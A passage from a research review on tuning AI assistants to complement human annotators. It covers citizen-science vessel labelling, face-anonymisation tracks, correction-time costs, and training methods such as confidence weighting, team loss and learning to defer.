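- Six ignored it. All were middle performers, and four of them did worse than they had alone.
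- Five paid attention mainly when it reported a stall.

The remaining answers fitted none of these categories. One volunteer admitted to following the assistant "out of laziness".

Eleven middle performers described following advice only when unsure, a strategy that should work best with an assistant that is strong where the person is weak. All four who had the high-TPR assistant exceeded its 75% accuracy, while four of the five with the balanced assistant did worse than they had alone. The two with the high-TNR assistant both improved. These results fit complementary tuning, but the groups are so small that they show only that the idea is plausible.

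The high-TPR assistant was expected to have an advantage mainly because flags might lead people to look more carefully, and some volunteers commented on this. One volunteer usually replayed a video several times after a stall recommendation and wrote that "Often, this helped me catch a stall I missed". Inkpen and colleagues take such comments as support for high-TPR tuning, since that assistant recommends more stalls. But both volunteers they quote on this had the high-TNR assistant, which flagged only 12 of the 40 videos, 11 of them correctly. People may be less willing to replay videos for the high-TPR assistant, which flagged 28, nine of them wrongly. The platform recorded how long each answer took, but the published results do not compare times on flagged and unflagged vessels, which could have shown whether people looked longer at flagged ones.

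Most volunteers did not work out which errors their assistant made. When asked after Stage 4 whether they knew, 72% disagreed or were unsure, and most believed that it made equally many errors on stalled and flowing vessels. Of the 33 people who had one of the two unbalanced assistants and answered the question, only nine identified the type of vessel on which it made more errors. Any benefit from the high-TPR assistant therefore did not depend on people understanding its bias.

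Warning the volunteers about false stalls might have helped. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), people who read descriptions of how an AI behaved on particular groups of items were more accurate when working with it on some tasks, and on one task they beat both the AI and unaided people. But the warning could also make volunteers reject real stalls, so a designer would have to test the wording.

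Volunteers who improved were also more likely than those who got worse to rate the assistant above themselves (16 of the 30 improvers who answered the survey, against one of the 11 people who got worse). Inkpen and colleagues suggest that trust in the assistant led people to use it more. Skill could explain the result equally well, because weaker volunteers were right to rate the assistant above themselves and had the most room to improve.

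### From a balanced test to the real game

If the volunteers' TPR and TNR stayed as they were in the experiment, accuracy in the ordinary game, where only a fifth of the vessels are stalled, would be:

| At 20% stalled | Assistant alone | Volunteers alone | Volunteers with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75% | 71% | 76% |
| High-TPR | 63% | 73% | 79% |
| High-TNR | 87% | 71% | 79% |

The high-TPR assistant no longer leads, and the high-TNR group makes the larger gain. The high-TPR team still achieves complementarity, but an organiser interested only in accuracy would do better to use the high-TNR assistant's labels directly. In practice, the low-prevalence effect would probably lower the volunteers' TPR, which would strengthen the case for a high-TPR assistant. The case would also be stronger if missed stalls were worse for the project than false alarms.

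*Exploring CrowdBots* (Michelucci, Onac and colleagues, 2022) reports that the ordinary game combines an average of seven volunteers' answers for each vessel, and that the combined answers correctly identify over 99% of the stalls and over 95% of the flowing vessels. An assistant that makes individuals more accurate could still make the combined answers less accurate if it leads all seven volunteers to make the same error. When the high-TNR assistant was wrong in the experiment, only 48% of the volunteers' answers were right, so a majority vote would often repeat its error. When the high-TPR assistant was wrong, 68% were right, so a majority vote would correct the error more often. Inkpen and colleagues measured only individual answers, so the effect on the finished dataset is unknown.

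### Replications and related results

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment. The platform's team has instead studied AI models that label vessels alongside the volunteers without advising them. Michelucci and colleagues entered one of the competition's winning models as a player in a 24-hour event in April 2021, and later that year had three models label an entire dataset that people had already analysed. Mixed groups of people and models reproduced the earlier human results at least as well as new groups of people did. Michelucci (2022) reports in the October slides *AI Readiness Supplement* that mixed groups also predicted experts' labels best. This supports combining people's and models' labels automatically, but it doesn't show how a volunteer would respond to an assistant's flags.

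Berger and colleagues also divided people by skill, into three equal groups based on unaided accuracy in five data sets, mostly medical. AI advice improved on working alone at every level, but they too measured the gain from the same score they used to sort people. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* avoids this problem by grouping radiologists in Singapore by seniority. With AI help, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 78.9% for junior residents and from 76.1% to 80.4% for senior residents. The consultants' rise from 82.3% to 83.9% could have been chance. Less experienced people again gained more, but the study did not compare different tunings of the AI.

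*Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* reports a test similar to the high-TPR condition, using a real AI on brain scans. The AI found 94% of the strokes but correctly cleared only 50% of the scans without one. Readers working alone had the opposite weakness, with a TPR of 75% and a TNR of 89%. With the AI's help, their TPR rose to 91% and their TNR fell to 84%. Their overall accuracy rose from about 79% to 88%, compared with 80% for the AI alone. Unlike in Stall Catchers, over-flagging did some harm, but the readers rejected most of the false alarms. About two-thirds of the scans showed a stroke, which favours a high-TPR assistant, and no readers used an AI tuned for high TNR instead.

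*Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) is the closest later test of the tuning question. It gave professional annotators either an AI that over-flags or one that flags only high-confidence cases.

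## When one kind of error takes longer to fix: marking faces in video

In Stall Catchers, correcting a false flag takes no longer than correcting a missed stall. In other annotation work, one kind of error takes much longer to correct, so annotators can be "weak" on it because they are slow as well as inaccurate. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023) studies a task of this kind, in which annotators mark every human face in a video so that software can blur it. A missed face takes more work to fix than an unnecessary blur, and it also matters more, because a face left unmarked in a single frame can reveal who the person is.

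The measures for this task are precision and recall (the TPR). The TNR doesn't apply, because nobody can count all the places in a video where there is no face.

### Accept, reject or solve

The assistant draws a box around each face it finds and links the boxes for one face across frames into a track. Before the main experiment, Xu and colleagues held two pilot sessions, each with ten annotators, and recorded their screens as they corrected such tracks in a video of a busy shopping scene. They sorted what the annotators did into three actions:

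- **Accept:** leave a correct track alone, which takes no clicks.
- **Reject:** delete a track that does not follow a face. Two clicks remove the whole track, however many frames it covers.
- **Solve:** mark a face that the assistant missed, or repair a track that fits badly. The annotator has to adjust the box as the face moves, which can mean work on every frame.

Rejecting a false track improves precision, and marking a missed face improves recall. The annotator has to notice a missed face before she can mark it, whereas a false track is already shown on the screen.

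Suppose a video contains 20 faces, and an annotator needs 5 seconds to delete a false track but 3 minutes to add a missing one.

| | Correct tracks | False tracks | Missed faces | F1 | Correction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-precision assistant | 14 | 1 | 6 | 80% | 18 minutes |
| High-recall assistant | 19 | 10 | 1 | 78% | 4 minutes |

The F1 score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct tracks, false tracks and missed faces. It weights false tracks and missed faces equally, so the high-precision assistant scores slightly better. But the high-recall assistant leaves the annotator far less work. It has nine more false tracks and five fewer missed faces, so it saves time overall as long as deleting a false track takes less than 100 seconds. This is the earlier rule for weighing misses against false alarms, with each error weighted by the time the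 annotator needs to fix it.

### A zealous and a restrained assistant

Xu and colleagues built two assistants from the same face detector, RetinaFace, which gives each possible face a confidence score from 0 to 1.

The "restrained" assistant kept only detections that scored at least 0.8. ByteTrack, an existing tracker designed for fully automatic use, joined them into tracks.

The "zealous" assistant kept every detection that scored at least 0.01, a threshold so low that it produces clusters of overlapping boxes on small faces and many tracks that last only a few frames. In the pilot sessions, annotators had spent most of their time on a small share of bad suggestions, mainly tiny boxes, duplicates and short tracks. Xu and colleagues therefore wrote their own tracker, which keeps only the highest-scoring box in each cluster and deletes tracks shorter than ten consecutive frames. The tracker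 discards some real faces, but annotators marked a face from scratch much faster than they filled the gaps between scattered detections.

The aim was to give both assistants about the same F1 score, but there were no reference labels to check this until the experiment was over. The zealous assistant had an F1 of 90.9%, compared with 93.4% for the restrained one. A developer choosing by F1 would have picked the restrained assistant, even though the zealous one proved more useful.

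The zealous assistant had both a lower threshold and a tracker adapted to the annotators' habits, so the experiment compares two complete systems rather than two thresholds on one model. Testing the new tracker at a threshold of 0.8 as well would have helped to show how much of the benefit came from higher recall and how much from tidier tracks.

### Time and quality with each assistant

The participants were 78 professional data annotators, in three groups of 26 with similar average experience. Each annotator marked the faces in 24 clips of indoor social activities, filmed with wearable cameras. Each clip lasted 30 seconds (900 frames). One group worked without an assistant, one corrected the restrained assistant's tracks, and one corrected the zealous assistant's tracks. Everyone could use a standard tool that fills in the boxes between two frames marked by hand. The annotators earned their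 usual hourly rate, so they had no financial reason to hurry.

| | Assistant alone (F1) | Final labels (F1) | Hours per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 94.5% | 1.05 |
| Restrained assistant | 93.4% | 96.9% | 0.91 |
| Zealous assistant | 90.9% | 96.8% | 0.73 |

Both teams achieved complementarity, since their labels were better than the unaided group's and their own assistant's. Their F1 scores were nearly equal, but the zealous group started from worse labels and took 20% less time. It also had significantly higher recall than the restrained group (p < 0.01), which matters most for anonymisation. Its precision was presumably a little lower, since the F1 scores were so close. On clips with three or more faces at once, the zealous group produced fewer results with very low recall.

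The time saved depended on the number of faces in the clip and the annotator's experience. On clips with only about one face to follow, the three groups took about the same time, probably because the standard tool already handles a single face well. On clips with more faces, the zealous group was faster than the other two. The restrained assistant saved time only for annotators with more than about 17 months' experience, while the zealous one also helped newer annotators.

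The time measurements are imperfect because the timer kept running when an annotator left a clip open and restarted when she returned to saved work. Xu and colleagues therefore discarded 420 of the 2,780 timings (15%), including all 36 from one annotator in the unaided group whose work was poor. They set the upper cut-off separately for each group, based on its median and spread, so a faster group could have a lower cut-off, which might exaggerate its lead. The study logged 3,466 hours of work, including a second stage without assistants. At the average times in the table, the first stage accounts for only about 1,650 hours, which would leave about two hours for each second-stage clip. The total therefore probably includes a good deal of idle time.

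The reference labels make the quality scores less reliable. Xu and colleagues combined the participants' labels, using equal numbers of manual and assisted submissions for each clip, and an expert then corrected the result. A face that everyone overlooked could be missing from the reference, which would make every group's recall look too high. Annotators who left an assistant's box in place would also agree with each other more than people who drew boxes by hand, so the reference may favour the assisted groups. This affects the comparison with unaided work more than the comparison between assistants, and it doesn't affect the timings.

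The statistical tests also appear to count every clip as a separate observation, although each annotator supplied up to 24. The large difference in time could well remain significant under a stricter test, but borderline results may not, such as the finding that novices had higher recall with the zealous assistant than without one (p = 0.048).

### After the assistance ended

In the second stage, all three groups marked faces in 12 new clips without an assistant. The restrained group was slower than both other groups, especially on clips with many faces, even though it had spent two to three weeks adding faces that its assistant had missed. Novices accounted for most of the difference in speed. The restrained group's recall was also lower than the zealous group's, mainly among experienced annotators. The zealous group worked as fast as the people who had never had an assistant.

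Xu and colleagues suggest that the restrained assistant's tracks, which came from a tracker not designed for human correction, were poor training for novices. They also suggest that weeks of seeing labels with missing faces may have lowered annotators' standards.

Without the assistant, the zealous group's recall varied more from clip to clip, with a longer tail of poor results on the hardest clips. Novices again seem to have been mostly responsible. The assistant had apparently helped some weaker annotators work to a higher standard than they did alone.

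It is less certain that the restrained assistant harmed anyone's skills. The study matched the groups on experience but did not measure their unaided speed before the first stage, so the restrained group may have been slower to begin with. If so, part of the zealous group's lead over it in the first stage would also reflect differences between the people rather than the assistants. The comparison between the zealous and unaided groups is more reliable, because they worked at the same speed when neither had help. Xu and colleagues also mention the two assisted groups' "continued higher recall" in the second stage, which suggests that the restrained group's recall may have improved less than the zealous group's, without falling below that of people who had never had help.

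Experiments on other tasks have found different effects after AI help ends. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people a chatbot for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In an experiment with 585 people, those who had used the chatbot solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who never had it. People who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who said they had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. People chose how to use the chatbot, so other differences between these groups may explain the gap.

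*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite among medical novices learning to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. Those who had AI help on earlier cases did better on later cases without it. The paper argues that AI harms learning when it gives people a finished answer to copy, and supports learning when it shows them which features of a case lead to the answer. A box around an overlooked face shows the annotator what she missed, and the zealous assistant drew more such boxes. That might explain why its users kept up better, but the face study did not test this.

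### Correction time in other labelling tasks

*OpenVeil* (Yang and Hostens, 2026) takes a similar approach to hiding people in 1,173 videos of calf barns. By itself, its detector, set to a threshold of 0.05, covered every person in the test frames but would put a false box on every ordinary frame, often because a calf looks like a crouching person. A second model checks each box and removes most of the false ones before a reviewer sees them. With this check, 3.3% of ordinary frames had a false box, and the system still covered all 172 people.

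One of the two authors reviewed 3,194 frames in about 2.4 hours, deleting 1,763 of the 6,362 proposed boxes and adding only 18. Review can be fast when nearly every correction is a deletion, but Yang and Hostens did not time the same work with a high-precision system. Their test also shares a weakness with the face study. The reviewer created the reference boxes while checking the system's proposals, so a person missed by both the system and the reviewer is not counted as an error.

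False boxes take up even less time when nobody has to delete them. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, doctors looked for lesions in videos from a swallowed camera. Although 63% of the AI's boxes were false, average reading time fell from 17.9 to 13.7 minutes. In the 131 patients with suspected bleeding, the doctors found 98% of the more significant lesions with the AI and 83% without it.

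To apply the face study's reasoning, a designer needs to know how long it takes to delete, repair and add a label, but studies seldom report these times separately. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) gives an average of 6.3 to 11.6 seconds per box, depending on the dataset, but does not separate drawing a box from correcting or accepting one. Ryabtsev, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining the annotation process by radiologists of volumetric medical images*, estimate effort in mouse clicks rather than time. In their system, a radiologist deletes a false lesion with one click but has to trace the outline of a missed one.

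However, clicks are an unreliable measure of working time. *voxmap-studio* (Yamaguchi, 2026) measured both for one annotator who marked who was speaking in recorded meetings. Starting from an automatic draft with its uncertain parts highlighted reduced the number of edits from 761 to 278 (63%). Working time fell by only 12%, from 115 to 101 seconds per minute of audio, probably because the annotator still had to listen to the recording.

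The time an AI draft saves varies widely between tasks. In *Speeding up the annotation process in semantic segmentation industrial applications* (2026), correcting an AI's outlines took 73% to 84% less time than drawing them from scratch, since much of the manual work was tracing thin, complicated boundaries. In *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, two eye doctors marked lesions on the same 36 images, and only one of them saw the AI's boxes on each image. The boxes made no significant difference to the time taken (p = 0.52), although the doctors marked more lesions with them. Some of the extra marks may not be real lesions, so this doesn't show that the labels were better.

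A difficult correction can also affect quality, because people may avoid making it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Some only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right one. Those with the extra step let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse. This supports giving the assistant the laborious part, since annotators may otherwise leave it undone.

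### When high precision is the better choice

The case for a zealous assistant depends on false suggestions being quick to remove. Completely wrong suggestions often are, but partly wrong ones may need repair. Xu and colleagues found that tracks which follow a face badly take the longest to fix, because the annotator must either redo them or adjust them frame by frame.

Partly wrong suggestions are common in some tasks. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2025), 18 people marked events in surveillance-style videos. AI suggestions reduced the average time from 190 to 146 seconds. The annotators deleted none of the suggested segments, but they moved the boundaries of 65% and split or merged 57%. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) had annotators label the roles that words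 play in a sentence. Machine suggestions that people had partly used and improved made up 65% of the final label sets, and the suggestions saved little time. If repairing a poor suggestion takes longer than creating a label from scratch, the assistant should suggest only what it is likely to get right.

High precision is also preferable when every flag takes a long time to check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in the main US food-aid programme and assumes that a caseworker spends five minutes on each flag, true or false. A false flag takes up that time without correcting a payment, so the earlier cost rule allows far fewer of them than when deleting one takes two clicks.

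False suggestions do the most harm when people can't recognise them. In the sleep-recording study, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, experts revised their own markings using the AI's suggestions. They found more of the arousals, but their precision fell because, on average, they could not reliably tell the AI's false suggestions from correct ones.

How well people recognise false alarms can also depend on the type of finding. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large benign calcifications, 46% of those about small ones, and 21% of those about benign masses. A designer with similar figures could raise the AI's threshold only for the types of finding where readers often fail to reject false alarms, if the additional misses were acceptable.

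## Training an assistant for the team's accuracy instead of its own

Xu and colleagues built their zealous assistant on an existing face detector. A designer who can retrain the model can also influence which items it gets right. All the methods for this need items with trusted labels, but they differ in what else the designer has to know.

| Method | Data needed besides items with trusted labels |
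|---|---|
| Move the threshold | How annotators respond to correct and false flags |
| Weight one kind of error, or resample the classes | How much worse one error is than the other |
| Weight the items that people find hard | Unaided labels from several people on a sample of the training items |
| Train on the team's loss | A model of when people follow advice |
| Learn to defer | A person's unaided label for every training item |
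| Set limits on harm and recovery | The person's provisional answer, and later the true answer, for every item during the work |

### Thresholds and class weights

Moving the threshold takes the least work of any method and is the easiest to reverse, but finding more stalls this way also produces more false flags.

Class weights act during training instead. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest value of

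Ordinary loss = average of ℓ(AI's answer, true label)

where ℓ is the penalty on one item. A common penalty is the log loss, −ln of the probability that the model gave to the true label. If a vessel is stalled, a model that gave "stalled" 80% pays 0.22, and one that gave it 20% pays 1.61. To make the model miss fewer stalls, the designer can multiply the penalty on every stalled vessel by a weight w. Showing the model each stall w times has the same effect. So does keeping only one in w of the flowing vessels, though this wastes data.

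With plenty of data, a flexible model trained with a weight of w gives a vessel whose true chance of being stalled is p a score of wp / (wp + 1 − p). With a weight of 3, a vessel with a 25% chance scores 50%, so the weighted model with a threshold of 0.5 flags the same vessels as the unweighted model with a threshold of 0.25. In this case, weighting has the same effect as moving the threshold but takes longer. It also makes the model's probabilities wrong, which matters if annotators see them or if software uses them to decide which items a person should check.

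Weighting is more useful for a model that is too simple to fit all the data, because the model has to make some errors and the weights influence where it makes them.

### More weight on items that people find hard

A class weight treats all stalls alike, although annotators find some of them easily. The designer could instead give each training item a weight based on how often people get it wrong. Amin, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Give Weight to Human Reactions*, propose using people's confidence, because it helps to predict whether they will take advice. They assume that a person keeps her own answer when her confidence C is above some threshold and otherwise adopts the AI's answer. The AI's accuracy on an item then matters only as often as she follows it, so the best weight is

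w = chance that she follows the advice = 1 − F(C)

where F(C) is the chance that her threshold is below C. If her threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the weight is simply 1 − C. An item on which people are 60% confident gets a weight of 0.4, four times that of an item on which they are 90% confident.

In simulated college admissions, this weighting usually improved the team even when the assumed distribution of thresholds was wrong. The gain was largest when the ordinary AI was accurate on the same cases as the people. But when the simulated people accepted nearly all advice, the weighted AI made the team worse, because it was less accurate on the easy cases and people were no longer deciding those cases themselves.

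In a follow-up paper, *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024) found in simulations that weighting items by human confidence worked better than weighting them by human accuracy, especially when people misjudged their own ability. The accuracy method gives a high weight to items that people confidently get wrong, but training the AI on these items doesn't help if people ignore its advice. The confidence method gives such items almost no weight. If annotators miss faint stalls because they are certain that the vessels are flowing, the confidence method trains the AI to neglect the errors that complementary tuning is meant to catch. Confidence ratings from the unaided baseline would show whether this is likely.

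Mahmood and colleagues also tested the method on real people, who sorted pictures into five kinds of everyday object, such as golf balls, and five breeds of dog. In a pilot study, about nine people labelled each of 500 training pictures. The researchers measured confidence as the share of people who gave the most common answer, then used a neural network to estimate it for the other 9,000 or so training pictures. In the main experiment, 130 other people each labelled 18 pictures with advice from either an ordinary AI or a confidence-weighted one.

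| | People alone (pilot) | Ordinary AI alone | Team with ordinary AI | Weighted AI alone | Team with weighted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 86% | 82% | 63% | 86% |
| Dogs | 46% | 61% | 55% | 71% | 64% |
| All pictures | 66% | 73% | 68% | 67% | 75% |

The weighted AI was six points less accurate than the ordinary one, but its team was seven points more accurate (p < 0.001). That team also beat both of its members, while the team with the ordinary AI did worse than the AI alone. Most of the improvement came from the dogs. On objects, people mostly ignored the weighted AI's many errors. (The paper's table marks the rise from 82% to 86% on objects as highly significant and its text calls it insignificant. A rough calculation from the number of answers supports the text.)

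This is the best live evidence for training an assistant to complement people, but the researchers had to stop training both models at about 65% accuracy, because fully trained models were so accurate that people could add little. A designer who only wanted correct labels for this task would have finished training the ordinary model and used its answers. The result is more relevant to tasks where even the best available model is only about as good as the annotators.

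### Putting the person's response into the loss

Confidence weighting is a simple case of a more general idea, which is to train the AI on the loss of the team's final answers:

Team loss = average of ℓ(final answer, true label)

The final answer depends on the item, the AI's answer and the person's answer. To calculate the loss during training, the designer needs a rule that predicts how the person will combine them. Mahmood and colleagues' rule depends only on the person's confidence, so they can calculate all the loss weights before training starts.

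In practice, she may also consider how confident the AI is. In the setting that Bansal and colleagues studied, she accepts the AI's answer when it is confident enough and otherwise solves the item herself. A correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake costs β points, and solving an item costs λ points of effort. If she is right with probability a when she solves an item, it pays her to accept whenever the AI's confidence is at least a − λ / (1 + β). The team's expected payoff on the item is then

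(1 + β) × h − β, if she accepts

(1 + β) × a − β − λ, if she solves it herself

where h is the probability that the AI gives to the true label. The training loss is minus the average payoff.

Fixed weights don't work here because whether an item counts depends on the AI's confidence, which changes during training. Bansal and colleagues considered recalculating the weights in rounds, but in their early analysis the results tended to oscillate. Training directly on the payoff raised a different problem. When the person solves an item herself, the AI's answer doesn't affect the payoff, so small changes to the model make no difference and training has no gradient to follow. The researchers got around this by starting from a model they had already trained in the ordinary way.

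The tests used two synthetic and four real data sets, two types of model and a simulated person. In the main tests, β was 1, λ was 0.5, and the person was always right when she solved an item herself. She therefore accepted the model's answer when its confidence was at least 75%, and earned 0.5 points for each item she solved. The next table shows three of the results for the simpler type of model, with ordinary loss and with team loss.

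| | AI accuracy | Expected payoff | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 86% → 69% | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.59 → 0.65 |
| Deaths in hospital | 88% → 88% | 0.69 → 0.76 | 0.80 → 0.77 |
| Credit risk | 73% → 48% | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.58 → 0.50 |

The expected payoff, which training aimed to raise, rose in 10 of the 12 combinations of data and model. But the actual payoff, which counts only whether the final answers were right and who did the work, fell in nine of the 12, including all eight with real data. The two can diverge because a correct answer given with 99% confidence has a higher expected payoff than the same answer given with 80%, although the label is no better. In the credit data, the AI learned to be unsure about everything, so the person solved every item and the payoff was exactly 0.5. Accepting the ordinary model's confident answers would have given a higher payoff.

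Bansal and colleagues argue convincingly that the most accurate AI is not necessarily the best adviser, but they do not provide a dependable way to train a better one. They describe the mismatch between the two payoffs as a basic obstacle and call for tests with real people.

### Learning to defer

The other founding paper on team training has better results, but in a different arrangement. In Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), *Learning to Complement Humans*, the AI does not advise anyone. It either labels an item itself or pays a cost c to ask a person, whose answer then becomes the label. The training loss is

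ℓ(q × person's answer + (1 − q) × AI's answer, true label) + c × q

where q, between 0 and 1, is the system's tendency to ask the person about that item. When q is close to 1, the AI's own answer hardly affects the loss, so training concentrates on the items that the AI will have to decide. The older approach was to train the AI first and only then work out when to ask.

Wilder and colleagues compared the two approaches on two tasks. In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sort pictures of galaxies into five classes. The researchers trained on 10,000 pictures and tested on 4,000, treating one volunteer's label as the person's answer and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers as the truth. The medical task was to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using 127 slides that pathologists had judged under time pressure. The next table gives the average reduction in total loss (errors plus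 a penalty for asking a person) for the version of the method that estimates whether a person's answer is worth the penalty.

| | Simplest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | 39% | 9% |
| Cancer slides | 4.5% | 0.03% |
| Cancer slides, missed cancers count double | 5.1% | 1.7% |

Joint training helped most when the model was too simple to do everything well, and it tended to help more when one kind of error was worse than the other. Both findings fit the earlier point about weights, since choosing where to err matters only if the model can't avoid errors. They also suggest that the gains will be small for a large modern model, unless the task is still hard for it.

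On the cancer slides, more than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing 10% of the slides. The separately trained AI was wrong on 29% of that group, while the jointly trained AI made no errors there. In exchange, the jointly trained AI made more errors on slides where the pathologists were almost perfect. Joint training thus made the AI complement the pathologists without anyone having to specify in advance where they were weak. But 10% of 127 slides is about 13, so the improvement in that group amounts to about four slides, and the total loss fell by only 2%.

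Researchers now usually call this approach learning to defer, a name from Madras, Pitassi and Zemel's *Predict Responsibly* (2018). Earlier systems could decline to answer at a fixed price, whoever received the item. Madras and colleagues made the price depend on how likely the person is to be wrong about that particular item:

Team loss = average of (1 − s) × AI's loss + s × (person's loss + cost of asking)

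Here s is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't. This yes/no choice is awkward to train because it can't change gradually. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, solved the problem by treating "ask the person" as an extra label. Their loss is lower when the model gives a high probability to the true label and, if the person was right about the item, to "ask the person".

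Suppose a vessel has a 70% chance of being stalled, and the volunteer has an 80% chance of labelling it correctly. The scores that minimize this loss are in the proportions 70 to 30 to 80, which gives 39% for "stalled", 17% for "flowing" and 44% for "ask". Since "ask" scores highest, the system asks her. If her chance of being right were only 65%, "stalled" would score highest and the AI would choose that label. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the method therefore learns the ideal deferral rule described earlier, without estimating the person's accuracy and the AI's separately.

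That guarantee does not cover models of limited flexibility. *Classification Under Human Assistance* (2021) proves that training for the team's accuracy is NP-hard for a common family of classifiers, so no known method is sure to find the best solution in a reasonable time as the data grow. Mozannar and colleagues later proved the same for simple linear models, even when a perfect division of labour exists. The best AI and the best choice of items to give to people depend on each other, and the number of possible divisions doubles with every extra item. Developers therefore use approximations, and most of those in use by 2021 came without guarantees.

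Learning to defer also needs a person's label on every training item, and preferably a record of who gave it. *Forming Effective Human-AI Teams* (2022), which extends the approach to several experts, notes that Galaxy Zoo's labels can't be traced to individual volunteers, and that another popular data set gives only the distribution of people's answers. If the annotators change, the rule for choosing between them and the AI may no longer suit them.

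The data problem is worse for an assistant that gives advice than for one that defers. A person who labels deferred items never sees the AI's answer, so her unaided labels show what she would contribute, however the AI changes during training. When she answers after seeing advice, her answer depends on that advice, so answers collected with one version of the AI may not apply to the next. Training for advice therefore relies on assumed rules for how people respond to it.

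Deferral has its own drawbacks. Nobody checks the items the AI keeps, and the annotator labels the rest without help, so no flag can prompt her to take a second look. A model trained this way may also give poor advice, because training did little to improve its accuracy on the items it hands over.

### When complementing people costs their trust

*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models a person whose willingness to follow the AI on one item depends on what it told her about others. The rules for advice so far have assumed that it doesn't. In the model, she always keeps her answer when she feels sure. When she is unsure, she follows the AI with a probability that falls each time it contradicts her on an item where she felt sure, whether or not the AI was right.

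Let D be the share of her sure items on which the AI disagrees with her. She then follows it on a share 1 − D of her unsure items and keeps her own answer on the rest. If the AI's error rate on unsure items is A and hers is H, and her willingness to follow is unrelated to which items the AI gets right, then

Team error on unsure items = (1 − D) × A + D × H = A + D × (H − A)

On items the annotator is sure about, the team's error rate is her own, and the AI can't change it. The team's overall error rate is the average of its rates on the items she is sure about and the items she isn't, weighted by the number of each.

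Suppose an annotator is wrong on 40% of the items she is unsure about, and the AI is wrong on 20% of them. If the AI disagrees with her on 10% of the items she is sure about, the team's error rate on the unsure items is 20% + 0.1 × 20%, or 22%. If it disagrees on 50%, the rate is 30%, and the team loses half of the AI's possible benefit.

Improving the AI can therefore make the team less accurate. Suppose that retraining reduces the AI's error on unsure items from 20% to 15% but raises disagreement on sure items from 10% to 50%. The team's error on unsure items then rises from 22% to 27.5%. Under the formula, each disagreement on sure items also adds more to the team's error when the AI is better on unsure items, because the annotator loses more accuracy by ignoring it.

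Being right more often doesn't fully solve the problem. If she is right on 90% of her sure items, an AI that made no errors would still contradict her on the other 10%. To get D below 10%, it would have to agree with some of her mistakes. For yes/no labels and independent errors, Amin and colleagues show that

D = α × e + (1 − α) × (1 − e)

where α is her accuracy on sure items and e is the AI's error rate on them. At an α of 50%, D is 50% whatever the AI does, so more accurate answers can't win her trust. The paper also proves, for a simple type of model, that the trade-off gets steeper as a single AI approaches the best possible agreement. If agreeing with her and helping her pull the model in opposite directions, each further gain in agreement costs more and more accuracy on the unsure items.

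The model assumes that trust falls in direct proportion to disagreement, which is a strong assumption. The live picture-sorting experiment offers a rough check, if objects stand in for items people are sure about and dogs for items they are unsure about. The weighted AI was wrong on 37% of the objects and the ordinary AI on 14%, so the weighted AI must have contradicted people more. If errors were independent, the model would predict that people followed the ordinary AI on about 74% of the dogs and the weighted AI on about 54%. The accuracies in the table imply roughly 60% and 72%. These estimates give no sign of the large loss of trust that the model predicts, but they are too uncertain to show that people trusted the weighted AI more, because the figures for unaided people come from a separate pilot. People may need more than 18 pictures to lose trust in an assistant.

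### Two models instead of one

Amin and colleagues' remedy is to train two models and show the annotator advice from one of them on each item. The "complementary" model learns the true labels, with most weight on items where people are unsure. The "aligned" model learns to predict people's answers, with most weight on items where they are sure. Ideally, the system would show the aligned model's advice when the annotator feels sure and the complementary model's advice when she doesn't. Since it can't observe her confidence, it uses whichever model is more confident in its prediction.

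They tested this on the same objects and dogs. The "team-trained" AI in the table is a single model trained on the team error above.

| | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned model only | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary model only | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Team-trained AI | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, chosen by the person's confidence | 80.4% | 74.8% |
| Two models, chosen by the models' confidence | 82.6% | 75.1% |

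People alone were right 65.1% of the time. The paper reports relative gains of up to 9% over the team with the ordinary AI and 6% over the team with the team-trained AI, which are differences of 6.0 and 4.2 percentage points.

The researchers did not show this advice to anyone. They simulated people's answers from the errors in the earlier pilot study, and simulated people's reliance on the advice with the same rule they had used to design the system. The results show that two models would help if people's reliance followed that rule, but they are not evidence that it does.

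The pair of models was also much more accurate alone (82.6%) than with the simulated person (75.1%), so the team did not achieve complementarity. The team may have gained partly because the pair was a better classifier than the ordinary AI, whose training the researchers had again stopped early. Comparing the pair with a single model of equal accuracy would separate the effect of better classification from the benefit of keeping people's trust.

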